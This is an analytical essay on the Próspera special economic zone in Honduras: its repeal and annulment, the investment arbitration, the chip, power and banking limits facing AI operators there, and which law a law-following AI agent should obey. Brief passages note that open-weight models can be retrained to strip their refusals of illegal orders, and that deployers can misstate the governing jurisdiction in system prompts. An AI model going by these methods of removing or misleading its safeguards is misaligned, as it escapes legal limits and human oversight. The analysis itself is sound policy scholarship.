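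The guarantees also restrict changes short of repeal. They cover every right in the ZEDE framework, "either explicit or implicit", and under that framework most national law does not apply. If Honduras required human approval for every dismissal and extended the rule to Próspera, the promoter could argue that this too broke the guarantee. A government would then have to weigh the possible cost of arbitration before regulating an AI operator in the zone.

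### The repeal

Xiomara Castro won the 2021 presidential election after campaigning partly on abolishing the ZEDEs. Honduras Próspera cites a poll in which only 3 per cent of her voters named opposition to the zones as a main reason for their vote. That suggests the issue did not decide the election, but voters who gave other reasons may also have opposed the zones.

Monterroso resigned as Technical Secretary in January 2022. According to the company, a gunman had admitted that he had been hired to kill Monterroso, and had stopped when he recognised him as a pastor. The company nominated Jorge Colindres, a lawyer who had briefly worked for it, to succeed Monterroso.

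Congress approved two decrees on the zones by a show of hands during the night of 20 to 21 April, and the secretary declared both votes unanimous. Decree 32 was to remove the ZEDE articles from the constitution, and Decree 33 repealed the organic law immediately. The preambles ruled out compensation for any investor, but neither decree included provisions for existing zones. The company complains that Congress heard no evidence from CAMP, the zones or their investors and never discussed the transition period.

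Officials then gave conflicting accounts of the zones' status. The speaker of Congress called the investors criminals and said the zones were illegal companies that had ceased to exist. About a day later, a minister announced a working group with the same investors.

Decree 33 also repealed the decree by which Congress had ratified CAMP's members. Two days after Decree 33 was published, CAMP appointed Colindres as Technical Secretary. The company's position is that the old law remained in force for existing zones, so the appointment was lawful. The government maintains that neither CAMP nor the office of Technical Secretary still existed.

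Removing the constitutional articles required a second vote in 2023, which Congress never held. As a result, the constitution still allowed the zones for more than two years after their statute was gone.

### The claim and Honduras's exit from ICSID

Honduras Próspera filed its claim in December 2022 at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank's arbitration centre. In its *Request for Arbitration* (2022), the company put its possible losses at several billion dollars, "and as high as US$ 10.775 billion". It also claimed that it had repeatedly offered talks and mediation and that Honduras had refused.

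The case moved slowly. The tribunal was not complete until January 2024, and Honduras's attempt to disqualify a member then suspended it until August.

Honduras gave notice in February 2024 that it was leaving ICSID, and the withdrawal took effect that August. This did not end Próspera's case, because under the ICSID Convention a withdrawing state remains bound by the consent to arbitration it gave before leaving. CAFTA-DR also lets investors use other arbitration rules. The promoter of Ciudad Morazán, another ZEDE, started its own case in May 2025 under ICSID's Additional Facility, which covers disputes in which one side has no tie to an ICSID member. The promoter's claim could exceed $100 million.

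Honduras also tried to stop the case on 30 August 2024 by objecting that the company should have gone to Honduran courts first. Under customary international law, foreigners must normally use the local courts before anyone brings an international claim on their behalf, unless using those courts would obviously be futile.

### The annulment of September 2024

Three weeks after that objection, on 20 September 2024, a majority of the Supreme Court ruled that the ZEDE law and the constitutional amendments behind it were unconstitutional. Such a ruling ordinarily stops a law from applying in future, but this one applied retroactively, from the start. According to Honduras Próspera, the court acknowledged that it had never done that before.

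The court had upheld the same regime in 2014. The company says that Castro's government had since packed it with supporters, and points out that a member of the president's extended family presided over it. The complaint deserves some weight, but it also applies to the 2014 ruling, which came from a court that Congress had remade after four justices opposed the previous government. Both rulings therefore followed a change of judges that suited the government in power at the time.

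Lawyers disagree about whether the court could annul the zones retroactively. The company relies on Article 96 of the constitution, which bars retroactive laws except where a new criminal law favours the accused. It also cites a statute on constitutional cases, under which a ruling does not affect legal situations already finally settled. Juan Carlos Barrientos, a constitutional lawyer, told the Honduran newspaper La Prensa that Article 96 concerns penalties such as prison and fines, and that the court may choose whether a constitutional ruling applies retroactively or only to the future.

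Barrientos has the stronger position in practice because no Honduran court is higher than the one that ruled. He also accepts that investors who entered while the law was valid have grounds to go to an international tribunal.

Annulment from the start matters to businesses in the zone because it calls into question all of the zone's past acts, from company registrations to arbitration awards. A repeal that applied only to the future would have left those acts intact. Honduras Próspera complains that the ruling's few passages on existing investors both protect their rights and deny them.

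### The tribunal keeps the case

The arbitrators rejected Honduras's objection on 26 February 2025. ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections Under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025) starts from the ICSID Convention, under which a state that consents to ICSID arbitration gives up the usual requirement to use local courts first unless it states otherwise. The tribunal found no sign that Honduras had ever notified the centre of such a condition, though Costa Rica and Guatemala had.

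By then the objection would also have been hard to apply fairly, because a company sent to the Honduran courts would have had to ask them to protect its rights under a law that the Supreme Court had just declared void from the start.

The company set out its full case in October 2025. The following month, Castro's party lost the presidential election to Nasry Asfura of the National Party, which had created the ZEDEs. Honduras rejoined the ICSID arbitration system in 2026, but the zones' legal basis was still void that September.

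In March 2026 the tribunal refused to split the case into separate phases. States often ask for a split so that the tribunal rules on its jurisdiction first, which can end a case before the parties argue about damages. Honduras therefore cannot end the case early on jurisdictional grounds, and both sides have to prepare for a decision on the whole dispute.

### Why the claim fell from $10.8 billion to $1.6 billion

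In its 2022 request, Honduras Próspera said it could lose up to nearly $11 billion over the remaining decades of guaranteed stability if Honduras kept denying the guarantee and the rest of the investment was destroyed. News reports still often give this figure as the amount Próspera is suing for, but it was never a calculation of losses already suffered.

The 2025 memorial contains a similar number with a different meaning, which probably helps the confusion persist. Berkeley Research Group, the consultancy the company hired, valued the business plan at $10.6 billion, the average of four scenarios worth $1.4 billion, $4.7 billion, $9.9 billion and $26.4 billion. The most optimistic scenario assumes more than 1.6 million residents by 2049. Without it, the average falls to about $5.3 billion.

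The company is not asking for $10.6 billion. It wants its rights back, and if it cannot have them, it wants $1.63 billion, plus $1 million for threats and harm to its reputation. The consultants reached the larger amount in four steps:

1. They valued three projects on the assumption that each succeeds: a first town on Roatán ($1.1 billion), an industrial port at La Ceiba on the mainland ($297 million) and a later expansion on Roatán ($1.3 billion).
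2. They gave the first two projects a 69.8 per cent chance of success. The expansion depends on the first town, so its chance is 0.698 × 0.698, or about 48.7 per cent.
3. They added what the land would bring if the projects failed, which they put at $354 million before weighting. The expected value of the business without Honduras's actions came to $1.69 billion.
4. They subtracted $63.7 million for what the company still has.

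The second step is easy to attack because it takes the 69.8 per cent chance of success from the five-year survival rate of American management and property companies, adjusted for owners who close voluntarily. Surviving five years as a property company in the United States is much easier than building a town for 60,000 people on a Honduran island. If the chance of success were half as high, the same method would give roughly $0.8 billion.

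The consultants also halved the usual allowance for political risk in Honduras, reasoning that the zone's autonomy would protect it from national politics, but that protection has since failed. The company can reply that damages must be measured as if Honduras had kept its promises, but an investor in 2021 would still have had to allow for the chance that it would break them.

Part of the claim is for the share of taxes and fees that the company expected to receive for running the zone's government. Honduras might therefore have to compensate the company for taxes that people who never moved to the zone would have paid.

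Honduras produces about $37 billion of goods and services a year. The earlier figure of $10.775 billion would be about 29 per cent of that, and the present claim is about 4.4 per cent. Even the smaller amount would be a heavy burden on a poor country. The company also wants interest at four percentage points above an American benchmark rate, and those four points alone would add $65 million a year.

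The tribunal could award much less. The company has raised about $166 million from investors, and it argues that it should get back at least what it put in. An award of $166 million would be under half a per cent of Honduras's annual output.

Barrientos expects proof of loss to be a central question. He told La Prensa that Honduras has not expropriated any property from companies in the zones, and that these companies still have the same protection as everyone else. The company answers that it lost its rights under the ZEDE law, and that those rights were worth far more than its land.

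### What a tribunal can give back

CAFTA-DR allows a tribunal to award only money, the return of property, or both, along with costs. If it orders the return of property, it must let the state pay instead. The company has asked the tribunal to order Honduras to recognise its rights for the whole guaranteed period, but Honduras could refuse and pay.

It is also uncertain whether the power to make law counts as property that a tribunal can return. The company argues that its rights under the ZEDE regime are property under Honduran law, which may be right for its contracts and fee income. The argument is weaker for four seats on a council that makes rules for other people, because a state can normally take back rule-making power that it has delegated.

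Enforcement is also limited to money. Every member of ICSID must enforce payment of an award as if its own courts had ordered it, so the company could pursue Honduran assets in many countries. The convention does not require foreign courts to enforce anything else in an award, and no judge abroad could make Honduran officials accept a rule from Próspera's council.

Only Honduras can restore the zone's powers, and even a willing government would find it difficult. The Supreme Court annulled the constitutional amendments as well as the statute, so passing the statute again would not be enough. Congress would probably have to amend the constitution again, and the court would have to uphold the amendment.

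### A criminal complaint and offers of talks

By early October 2026, Próspera had sworn in a "civil prosecutor" and faced a criminal complaint alleging treason and usurpation of public functions, which means exercising official powers without holding the office.

In 2022, Castro's husband, the former president Manuel Zelaya, called the zones an act of treason. Castro's commissioner against the ZEDEs, Fernando García, said that everyone involved in creating or operating one had committed treason.

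Usurpation is the more practical threat because the annulment supports it directly. If the ZEDE law never legally existed, nobody in Próspera has held a public office under it, and swearing in a prosecutor looks like claiming a power that belongs to the state. Officials of the zone can answer that the stability guarantees keep the old law in force for them. The company is making the same argument in arbitration, but an award of damages there would not keep its staff out of prison. Honduran courts would hear the criminal case, and the country's highest court has already ruled that the law was void.

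The threat of prosecution could weaken the zone even without a trial. A business can wait years for compensation, but a Honduran lawyer or official may leave sooner to avoid the risk of arrest. Honduras Próspera reports that Honduran jurists who supported it in private declined to appear as experts for fear of retaliation.

Both sides have reasons to settle. The company has said since 2022 that it would prefer an agreement that lets it continue, and a settlement would spare Honduras the risk of a large award. The economic analyst Julio Raudales told La Prensa that the parties should examine together whether the signed commitments can still be carried out, since litigation costs more in the end.

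In a settlement, Honduras could more easily give the promoter money, land rights or ordinary tax benefits than a government of its own. Barrientos suggests that the companies adapt to the constitution and operate under the same conditions as any other investor. That would preserve the buildings and most of the jobs, but a clinic or an AI-run lender that came for the special rules would no longer have a reason to be there.

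### Did the protection work?

On one reading, the protection failed. It was meant to keep the ZEDE law in force whoever governed Honduras, but Congress repealed the law less than five years after CAMP approved the zone, despite the two-thirds rule and the transition period.

Erick Brimen told La Prensa that the repeal of the legal framework had kept out about $1 billion of potential investment and at least 10,000 jobs. The consultants estimate that the business has lost about 96 per cent of its expected value.

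On the other reading, the protection has held, because Próspera is still open. Brimen says the project had about 600 registered firms and some 3,500 jobs at its peak. Two years after the ruling, La Prensa found that firms in the zones were still operating, though without the legal conditions that had attracted them. The zone has also kept issuing rules. The government sent police onto Honduras Próspera's property in 2024, but the company concedes that Honduras "stopped short" of making it close.

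The company also kept finding investors. It reports raising $148.8 million, most of its total funding, in a round that continued after the repeal. Coinbase Ventures, the investment arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, joined in January 2025. The company's original target was $500 million by 2025, so the repeal may have cost it a great deal even if investors still thought the project worth backing.

Nearly all these figures come from the company, which has an interest in showing the tribunal that Honduras ruined a valuable business and in showing investors that the business is still operating. The continued operation is better established than the size of the loss, because a newspaper and the company's opponents can both see that the zone is open.

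Whether the treaties kept Próspera open is less clear. The prospect of a large award may have made the government cautious, and closing the zone by force would have strengthened the company's case. But Honduras may also have hesitated because of the jobs on Roatán, or because Castro's government was weak in Congress. The government never explained its restraint, so nobody can say how much of it was due to the arbitration.

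The second reading seems right about existing businesses, and the first about the zone's future. A firm already in Próspera that needed little from outside has been able to operate for more than four years since the repeal. But a firm that wanted to borrow heavily in reliance on the zone's law would have been unable to establish whether that law still existed.

Compensation would also go mainly to the promoter, Honduras Próspera, which brought the case with two affiliates. The stability agreement makes promises to other investors, but they are not parties to the case. An AI company renting an office in the zone would have to bring its own claim, and would need to be an investor from a country that has a suitable treaty with Honduras.

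Money is a poor substitute for a permissive rule when a principal needs the rule itself. If Honduras extended its labour law to Próspera, the freight company's AI agents would again have to ask a person before dismissing anyone, even if Honduras paid the company for the loss.

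## What an AI operation in a zone still needs from outside

Even if Próspera's rules were safe from repeal, an AI company there would have to import almost everything its systems run on. The zone can adopt a regulation in about two months, but nobody on Roatán makes accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Most suppliers are subject to another government's law, and several could stop the operation without any change to the zone's rules.

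### Who can cut off what

| Input | Who can cut it off | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The US government, through export licences; the manufacturer | Computing power rented abroad |
| Electricity | The island's utility; Honduras, which regulates it | Private generators running on imported fuel |
| Network links | Telecoms carriers; Honduras, which licenses them | Satellite service, which also needs a licence |
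| Access to a hosted model | The developer, at any time | Another developer's model |
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | The developer, but only before it publishes them | Any model whose weights are already public |
| Banking | Foreign banks and card networks | Cryptocurrency, where suppliers accept it |
| Staff | Honduras, by arresting people or refusing them entry | Remote workers, who stay under their own country's law |
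| Customers | Their own governments | Customers who come to the zone |

These threats take effect at different speeds. A developer can close an account in minutes, while chips already installed keep working for years. An operator would therefore worry most about losing what it has to keep buying: electricity, network service and, if it uses a hosted model, the model itself.

Honduras has the most control over the inputs that are physically on the island. The national regulator supervises Roatan Electric Company (RECO), the private firm that supplies the power. In July 2026 the regulator found errors in the June bills of 114 customers and ordered RECO to suspend those charges, according to Proceso Digital's *CREE ordena frenar cobros a abonados de RECO en Roatán* (2026). It also told RECO to explain its corrections and give other affected customers time to pay. An order to disconnect a customer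 for political reasons would be far more drastic, but RECO already obeys the Honduran government on smaller matters.

The network link is easy to cut, but it can be small if it carries only text. A hall with 2,500 accelerators, each producing 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second at about four bytes a token, would output about 10 megabytes, or 80 megabits, per second. An ordinary office connection can carry that, though video would need much more. An operator could keep a satellite link as a spare for text, but the satellite company would be another outsider able to switch it off.

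Banks are harder to replace. Most dollar payments between countries pass through American banks, and an operator needs ordinary money to buy chips and propane even if its customers pay in bitcoin. A bank can decline an account if it doubts that the company legally exists, and the Honduran Supreme Court's ruling gives banks a reason to doubt this about any company registered only in Próspera.

An AI business needs few people on site, but it needs some, and they can be arrested. On 21 September 2026, the office that represents the Honduran state in court filed a complaint for treason and usurpation that names Jorge Colindres and one other person. Honduras Próspera says it is not a party to the case. El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026) reports that the company answered a day later by proposing talks in two stages, the first of which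 would settle which rules now apply to its investment. Suppliers can see from the proposal that the company itself wants this question answered.

The company also cites a passage of the 2024 ruling that protects investment and property acquired in good faith. If that reading is correct, an AI company would probably keep its servers, but it would not necessarily be allowed to run them in ways that national law forbids.

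### American chip rules for Honduras and the Gulf

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of advanced chips. Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send these chips to about 40 countries, as Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains. They also needed one to send them to any country if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

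An interim rule in force since 19 November 2026 added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations that require a licence. Honduras is not among them or in the older groups, although Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists its neighbour Nicaragua as embargoed. An American supplier can therefore ordinarily ship accelerators to Roatán without a licence.

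The exception is computing power supplied to companies from the embargoed countries or Macau. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a licence is now required for any data centre in the world that provides them with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed adjusted for the precision of the arithmetic. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Splitting the chips among several connected sites does not avoid the limit.

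Chip export rules could hurt a zone that promises its customers secrecy. The supplier has to find out who owns the data centre's customers, and if the data centre won't say, the bureau presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. A data centre in Próspera that kept its customer list secret would therefore have trouble buying chips, even if every customer was Danish.

The restriction also applies after delivery. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre's operator needs American authorisation for chips it already has if it later starts renting enough computing power to a Chinese company. The bureau's power to require this is open to argument. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that selling computing capacity was outside its export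 rules, and that the bureau had supported a bill to widen its authority. The rule is open to public comment until January 2027, so the details may change.

The Gulf states have the money and electricity for large AI projects, but they face more US chip restrictions than Honduras because Washington worries that chips sent there will end up serving China. In October 2023 it extended its export licence requirements to Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Bahrain, Oman and the United Arab Emirates, among others, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).

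A rule of July 2026 moved the Emirates into a favoured group, but advanced chips still need a licence unless the recipient and all the end users are on an approved list. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists the approved parties, which include Emirati government agencies and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Two Emirati firms, G42 and Core42, are approved for 270 days, until April 2027, and must then become "U.S. companies" or apply again. A start-up in Dubai's financial centre would have to win approval, get a licence or rent computing power from someone who has it.

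Saudi Arabia has no such list, so the bureau could refuse to license the chips even if the country passed its draft Global AI Hub Law and let a server hall operate under a small state's permissive law.

None of these rules was written to stop a company from avoiding labour law. An American or European company that wanted AI agents to dismiss staff without human approval could legally buy chips for Roatán, and the rules would give the bureau no grounds to ask what the agents did. But the rules could be used for other purposes. The November rule lets the bureau add destinations, and countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions under it. Washington could add Honduras to the list much faster than Honduras could amend its constitution.

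### How much AI Roatán could power

La Prensa's *RECO impulsa energía más limpia y confiable con nueva planta en Roatán* reports that RECO opened a 25-megawatt propane plant, which the company says raised the island's installed capacity to 74 megawatts. The largest AI data centres in 2026 draw hundreds of megawatts, and one drawing 500 would need almost seven times Roatán's entire capacity.

The mainland could not make up the difference. Honduras's demand for electricity reached a record of about 2,134 megawatts on 5 May 2026, so the same data centre would add nearly a quarter to the country's peak. Two days after the record, power cuts left about 40 per cent of peak demand unserved, according to El Heraldo's *Casi 40% de la demanda de energía no fue suplida por racionamientos* (2026). *Enee enfrenta déficit de potencia firme para la demanda de 2027* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the national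 utility has 2,073 megawatts of firm capacity (what it can count on at any time) against expected demand of 2,289 megawatts in 2027.

A hall of 5 megawatts is a more realistic size. The number of accelerators it could run depends on a few assumptions:

1. An Nvidia H100, a common accelerator released in 2022, draws 0.7 kilowatts at full load.
2. Each chip's share of the server's other parts and the network equipment brings this to about 1.4 kilowatts.
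3. Cooling and electrical losses add about 40 per cent in a hot, humid climate, for a total of roughly 2 kilowatts.
4. Dividing 5,000 kilowatts by 2 gives 2,500 accelerators.

Newer chips draw more power, so the hall would hold fewer of them, perhaps 1,900, but each would do more than twice the work of an H100. If the H100s cost $25,000 apiece, the 2,500 chips would cost $62.5 million, more than a third of all the money Honduras Próspera has raised from investors.

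RECO could probably supply such a hall, but it would need to plan for it. Five megawatts is about 7 per cent of the island's installed capacity, but some of that capacity depends on the weather. Wärtsilä's *Project Spotlight*, from the company that built the older propane plant, lists 12 megawatts of solar panels and 3.9 of wind turbines on the island. At night with no wind, the two propane plants provide about 53 megawatts, and the hall would take more than 9 per cent of that while the hotels were also running their air conditioning. Roatán's large battery holds 26 megawatt-hours, enough to run the hall alone for about five hours.

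The hall would use about 44 million kilowatt-hours a year, so every ten cents on the price of a kilowatt-hour would cost the operator $4.4 million annually. Because power from imported propane is rarely cheap, an operator that wanted only computing power would choose almost any other location.

### Training a model and running one

A hall of 2,500 accelerators would need more than three years to train a frontier model, if that means one trained with 10²⁶ computing operations, California's legal threshold. The model would be badly out of date by then. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training, and large runs achieve perhaps 40 per cent of that. The hall would therefore manage about 10¹⁸ operations a second, or 8.6 × 10²² a day.

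The same arithmetic gives 37,000 accelerators and about 78 days if the operation takes all 74 megawatts, which would leave every home, hotel and clinic on Roatán without electricity. Frontier training there is therefore out of the question for now. Anyone who wants to train a frontier model outside American or European law would have to find a host with far more power, and the US government controls the chips in the obvious candidates in the Gulf.

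Running agents on a finished model is quite different from training one. A large model may need a server with eight accelerators, so the hall would have room for about 312 servers. If each could handle 50 agents at once, the hall could run about 15,600. The figure of 50 is a guess and could easily be several times too high or too low, since long tasks and larger models slow the servers down. Even a quarter of that total would be a big workforce for a company with a few technicians on an island.

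The freight company would need much less. A hundred agents would fit on two servers drawing about 32 kilowatts, less than a small hotel. Electricity would be no obstacle, and the company might prefer not to have servers in the zone. It could register in Próspera and rent computing power in Texas or Frankfurt, but the American or German host could then see who its customer is and cut it off.

The supply step is therefore a severe obstacle to training a model but a minor one to running agents. Adapting an existing model is closer to running agents, because further training on a narrow task takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the original model.

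### Patients travel, software does not

Próspera's gene-therapy clinics show that a small zone can attract customers for something their own countries would not allow, but the comparison makes AI companies' prospects look better than they are. A clinic's patient flies to Roatán, signs the papers and receives the injection there, so the whole transaction takes place under the zone's rules. The patient's government may disapprove, but it rarely tries to control what treatments adults get abroad. A clinic also needs only a few rooms and a modest number of rich visitors.

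Customers of an AI service normally stay at home and receive the output over the network, so the transaction reaches into a country with its own law and courts. Próspera claims on its website to have more than 500 active companies and more than 1,700 residents, la diaria reports. That would be a tiny market even if all the residents lived there, so nearly every paying customer would be somewhere else.

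The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers this situation. Article 2 applies the Act to providers and deployers outside the Union (those who supply an AI system and those who use it in their work) when people inside the Union use the system's output. According to the preamble, this is meant to prevent circumvention. Otherwise, a European firm could hire a contractor abroad to run a system that the firm could not lawfully run itself, and import only the results.

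Suppose the freight company employs drivers in Poland and moves its personnel agents to Próspera, where they decide whom to dismiss. The Act covers these decisions because the company uses them in Poland. It classes AI that decides on dismissals as high-risk and requires competent people to oversee it, though Europe is still phasing in this requirement. The Act does not quite require a person to sign each dismissal, but Polish labour law protects the drivers wherever the software runs, and European data protection law already gives people a qualified right to refuse decisions that software makes alone.

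Europe would find it hard to collect a fine from a company whose only assets are servers on Roatán, but it could pursue the employer in Poland, which has trucks, bank accounts and managers there. The output rule works mostly because someone who wants the output is within reach of European authorities. It is weaker where nobody in Europe orders the service, and courts may take years to settle what counts as "use" in the Union.

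Some AI businesses are more like the clinic. A company could use agents for its own research, trade on its own account, or train a small model and keep it, with no foreign customers to bring another country's consumer or labour law into play. Trading would still be subject to foreign market regulators, so research probably comes closest to being free of foreign law. Customers can also set up a subsidiary in the zone and have the agents work for it. This may avoid foreign law for bookkeeping, but not when the subsidiary's decisions affect workers in Poland.

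### Open-weight models as an alternative to moving

An operator that uses a hosted model depends on the developer's willingness to provide it. Open-weight models remove that dependence, because anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months.

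American export controls no longer block closed weights either. The November rule removed a control on the most advanced ones, which was part of a 2025 regulation that Washington never enforced. Closed developers still guard their weights for commercial and security reasons, but no one can recall a model once its weights are published.

Having a model's weights weakens the case for going to a zone at all. A law-following AI refuses illegal orders because its developer trained it to, and anyone who holds the weights can train it further without the developer's consent, which may remove the refusal. A principal who can remove it doesn't need to persuade the AI that a permissive rule in Próspera is the applicable law. The fifth of the six steps is then unnecessary, and the model would act the same way in Ohio.

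The law would still apply to the people who ran the operation. A zone might be useful to them if their own government could not easily arrest them or seize their equipment there. It is doubtful that Próspera offers that protection, because Honduran criminal law applies there and so, as Próspera accepts, do the country's treaties. In 2022 Honduras extradited its own former president, Juan Orlando Hernández, to the United States. Extradition usually requires that the act be a crime in both countries, so an operator guilty of fraud or extortion would have little protection. An operator that had only broken a foreign rule requiring human approval of dismissals would probably be safe, as long as it stayed out of the country whose rule it broke.

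The zone may still have some value. A four-month lag matters to a principal whose plan depends on having the strongest model available, and further training can make a model worse at other things. Most companies also would not want to break the law in an Ohio warehouse, even if the software did not refuse. The freight company's lenders, insurers and shareholders would ask whether the dismissals were legal. A retrained model would not help the company answer them, but a zone's permission might, in places that recognise it. Open weights are thus the easier route for a principal who is prepared to act illegally and hide, while the zone remains more attractive to one who wants to act openly and be able to defend it in court.

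## Which law a law-following AI in a zone would obey

A principal who wants to act openly through an agent that refuses illegal orders gains from a zone only if the agent treats the zone's rules as the law governing those orders. Nobody has settled how an agent should decide which law applies. The main article on law-following AI relies almost entirely on American law and is not about choosing between countries' laws.

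### Whose law governs an order that crosses borders

Kolt and colleagues write that an AI agent could follow the law of the place where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer or deployer is based, where its user is, or where the people affected by its actions are. They would choose among these using conflict of laws, the rules courts apply when a dispute involves several countries. They leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should have the final say.

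Suppose a holding company registered in Próspera buys majority stakes in forty food wholesalers in another country. It tells its AI agents to manage the wholesalers, bargaining with suppliers, setting pay and dismissing staff. The wholesalers' country has the law imagined earlier for the freight company, so a human must approve every dismissal and every large contract. The agents run on servers in Texas and use a Californian developer's model. Assume that Próspera, Texas and California have no such requirement.

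| Law the agents follow | In this example | What the agents do | Can the principal change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of operation | Próspera, if this means where the orders come from; the wholesalers' country, if it means where the decisions take effect | Act alone, or ask a human | Only on the first reading |
| Servers | Texas | Act alone | Yes, by renting servers elsewhere |
| Developer | California | Act alone | Yes, by using another developer's model |
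| Deployer | Próspera | Act alone | Yes, by registering elsewhere |
| People affected | The wholesalers' country | Ask a human | No, unless it leaves those people alone |

Most of these rules let the principal choose its law by moving something cheap, such as a server contract or a company registration. Of the rules in the table, only the one that applies the law of the people affected clearly prevents the principal from escaping legal limits this way.

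That rule has a serious drawback, because an agent's work may affect people in a hundred countries. A government that punishes criticism of its leaders could insist that agents everywhere refuse to help a newspaper its citizens can read. Telling agents to obey every law that might apply would produce the same result, since the most restrictive government would set the limits for everyone.

Courts avoid this by choosing the law separately for each issue. In the European Union, for instance, an employment contract cannot take away the protection workers have under the law of the country where they usually work. The law of the place where a company is registered usually governs who may sit on its board. An agent that applied these principles would follow Próspera's law on the holding company's internal affairs and the wholesalers' law on dismissals. It would therefore ask a human before dismissing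 anyone, and the principal would gain very little from the zone.

This result depends on the agent getting its facts from somewhere other than the principal. Kolt and colleagues suggest that an agent could work out the jurisdiction from location data, information about the user or deployer, and agreements that name the applicable law. The holding company controls most of these. It can open its account on Roatán and sign a service contract under Próspera law. It can also state in the system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions to the model, that Próspera's code governs everything the agents do. The survey calls for tests of whether agents identify the right jurisdiction. Those tests should include cases where the deployer lies about the jurisdiction.

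Other countries could also protect themselves without acting inside the zone. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a government's own agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacks a verified identity showing that it follows the law. They also propose that people should be able to cancel bad contracts that a lawless agent talked them into. If the verified identity also named the legal system that the agent follows, the wholesalers' banks and suppliers could turn away agents that recognise only Próspera's code. The proposal does not go that far, and this would work only if the banks and suppliers chose to check.

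### Which laws are on the list

O'Keefe and colleagues end their article with ten questions for further research. The second is which laws an AI agent should have to follow. They think requiring obedience to every law may be too burdensome, since it matters far more that an agent refrains from murder than from jaywalking. None of the ten questions is about which country's law an agent should follow.

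The length of that list may matter more than the choice of country. If it contains only the core of criminal and constitutional law, it probably omits a rule on human approval of dismissals. The agents would then run the wholesalers alone even if they followed the law of the wholesalers' country. Extortion, by contrast, would be on any list, and moving to Próspera would not help an extortionist because Honduran criminal law applies there.

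A zone therefore makes a difference only for laws that are important enough to be on the list of laws agents must follow and that the host state lets zones replace. In Próspera these include liability for accidents, which O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to respect, and perhaps employment and financial rules. A developer could try to close the gap by lengthening the list, but its agents would then refuse more often in ordinary business, and customers would notice.

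Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports on three days of discussion among more than forty scholars in Cambridge. Participants noted that differences between jurisdictions make testing difficult, because a test of legal reasoning that works for one place may not work for another. An agent that does well on American cases might do badly on Próspera's code, which borrows rules from many countries. Participants also asked whether an agent should interpret a law by its words or by its purpose. The agent's designer has to make that choice, and it then applies to every case the agent handles.

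### Does any law bind an AI?

An agent can break a law only if that law applies to it. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, calls this the law-grounding problem. The law imposes duties on persons, and an AI system is not a person, so an AI told to follow the law currently has no legal duties of its own to follow.

He compares two solutions. Under what he calls the Actual Approach, a legislature could make AI agents "legal actors", with duties of their own but not necessarily any rights. Under the Fictive Approach, people would call an agent's action illegal if a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. Some legislation already uses the second approach. According to Kolt and colleagues, California's and New York's frontier-model laws refer to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it.

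The Fictive Approach is easier because it needs no new legal category. O'Keefe thinks it will become strained as agents grow less like people. An agent may copy itself, erase its memory or deal with hundreds of people at once, and a judge would struggle to imagine a human doing the same. The approach also fails for laws that apply only to AI, since no human could break them. An employer is normally liable for an employee's conduct only if the employee committed a wrong, so holding an AI agent's principal liable in the same way requires that the agent be able to commit wrongs.

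A zone reverses some of these advantages. Under the Actual Approach, an agent has duties only where a legislature has created them, and a zone could create none. An agent could then follow the zone's law fully and still face no legal limits. The promoter would not need to write a permissive code, which might attract criticism, because passing no law on AI agents would be enough. Próspera has published no rule with AI in its title.

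The Fictive Approach works better there because Próspera's code does bind people. A human manager in the zone must take reasonable care and may not commit fraud, so an agent would have to meet the same standard. But the zone can relax its rules for people too. If it lets human managers dismiss staff without notice, agents can do the same, on a scale no human manager could match.

Neither approach handles the rule about human approval well. The duty falls on the employer, which is a legal person, so the agent has no duty of its own to break. A human manager who dismissed someone would not break the rule either, since a human would have made the decision. A better test is whether carrying out the order would put the principal in breach. This test is easy to apply in Próspera in one respect, because agents there act through registered companies, which have legal duties. But which duties a company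 has depends again on which country's law governs the dismissal.

A separate gap concerns who must make agents follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the law could place that duty on anyone who develops, possesses, deploys or uses an agent. A zone with wide powers could decline to impose it on deployers and users inside its borders. A developer in California might still have to comply with a Californian rule, if one existed, and its agents would then refuse illegal orders wherever they ran. An operator that trained its own model in the zone would not be covered by the Californian rule.

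### An order whose legality is in dispute

The examples so far have assumed that each place's law is clear. In Próspera, though, the validity of the zone's law is disputed, and a hypothetical case shows how much then depends on how the agent decides which law to obey.

As of late September 2026, the zone has sworn in a civil prosecutor. Suppose the zone's code lets this office collect unpaid taxes, and the prosecutor tells an agent to send demands to 200 companies and freeze the accounts of those that don't pay. Honduras's attorney general has called exercising such offices a usurpation of public functions, and in 2024 the Supreme Court annulled the law the zone is based on. The arbitral tribunal hearing the promoter's claim has not ruled. Should the agent send the demands?

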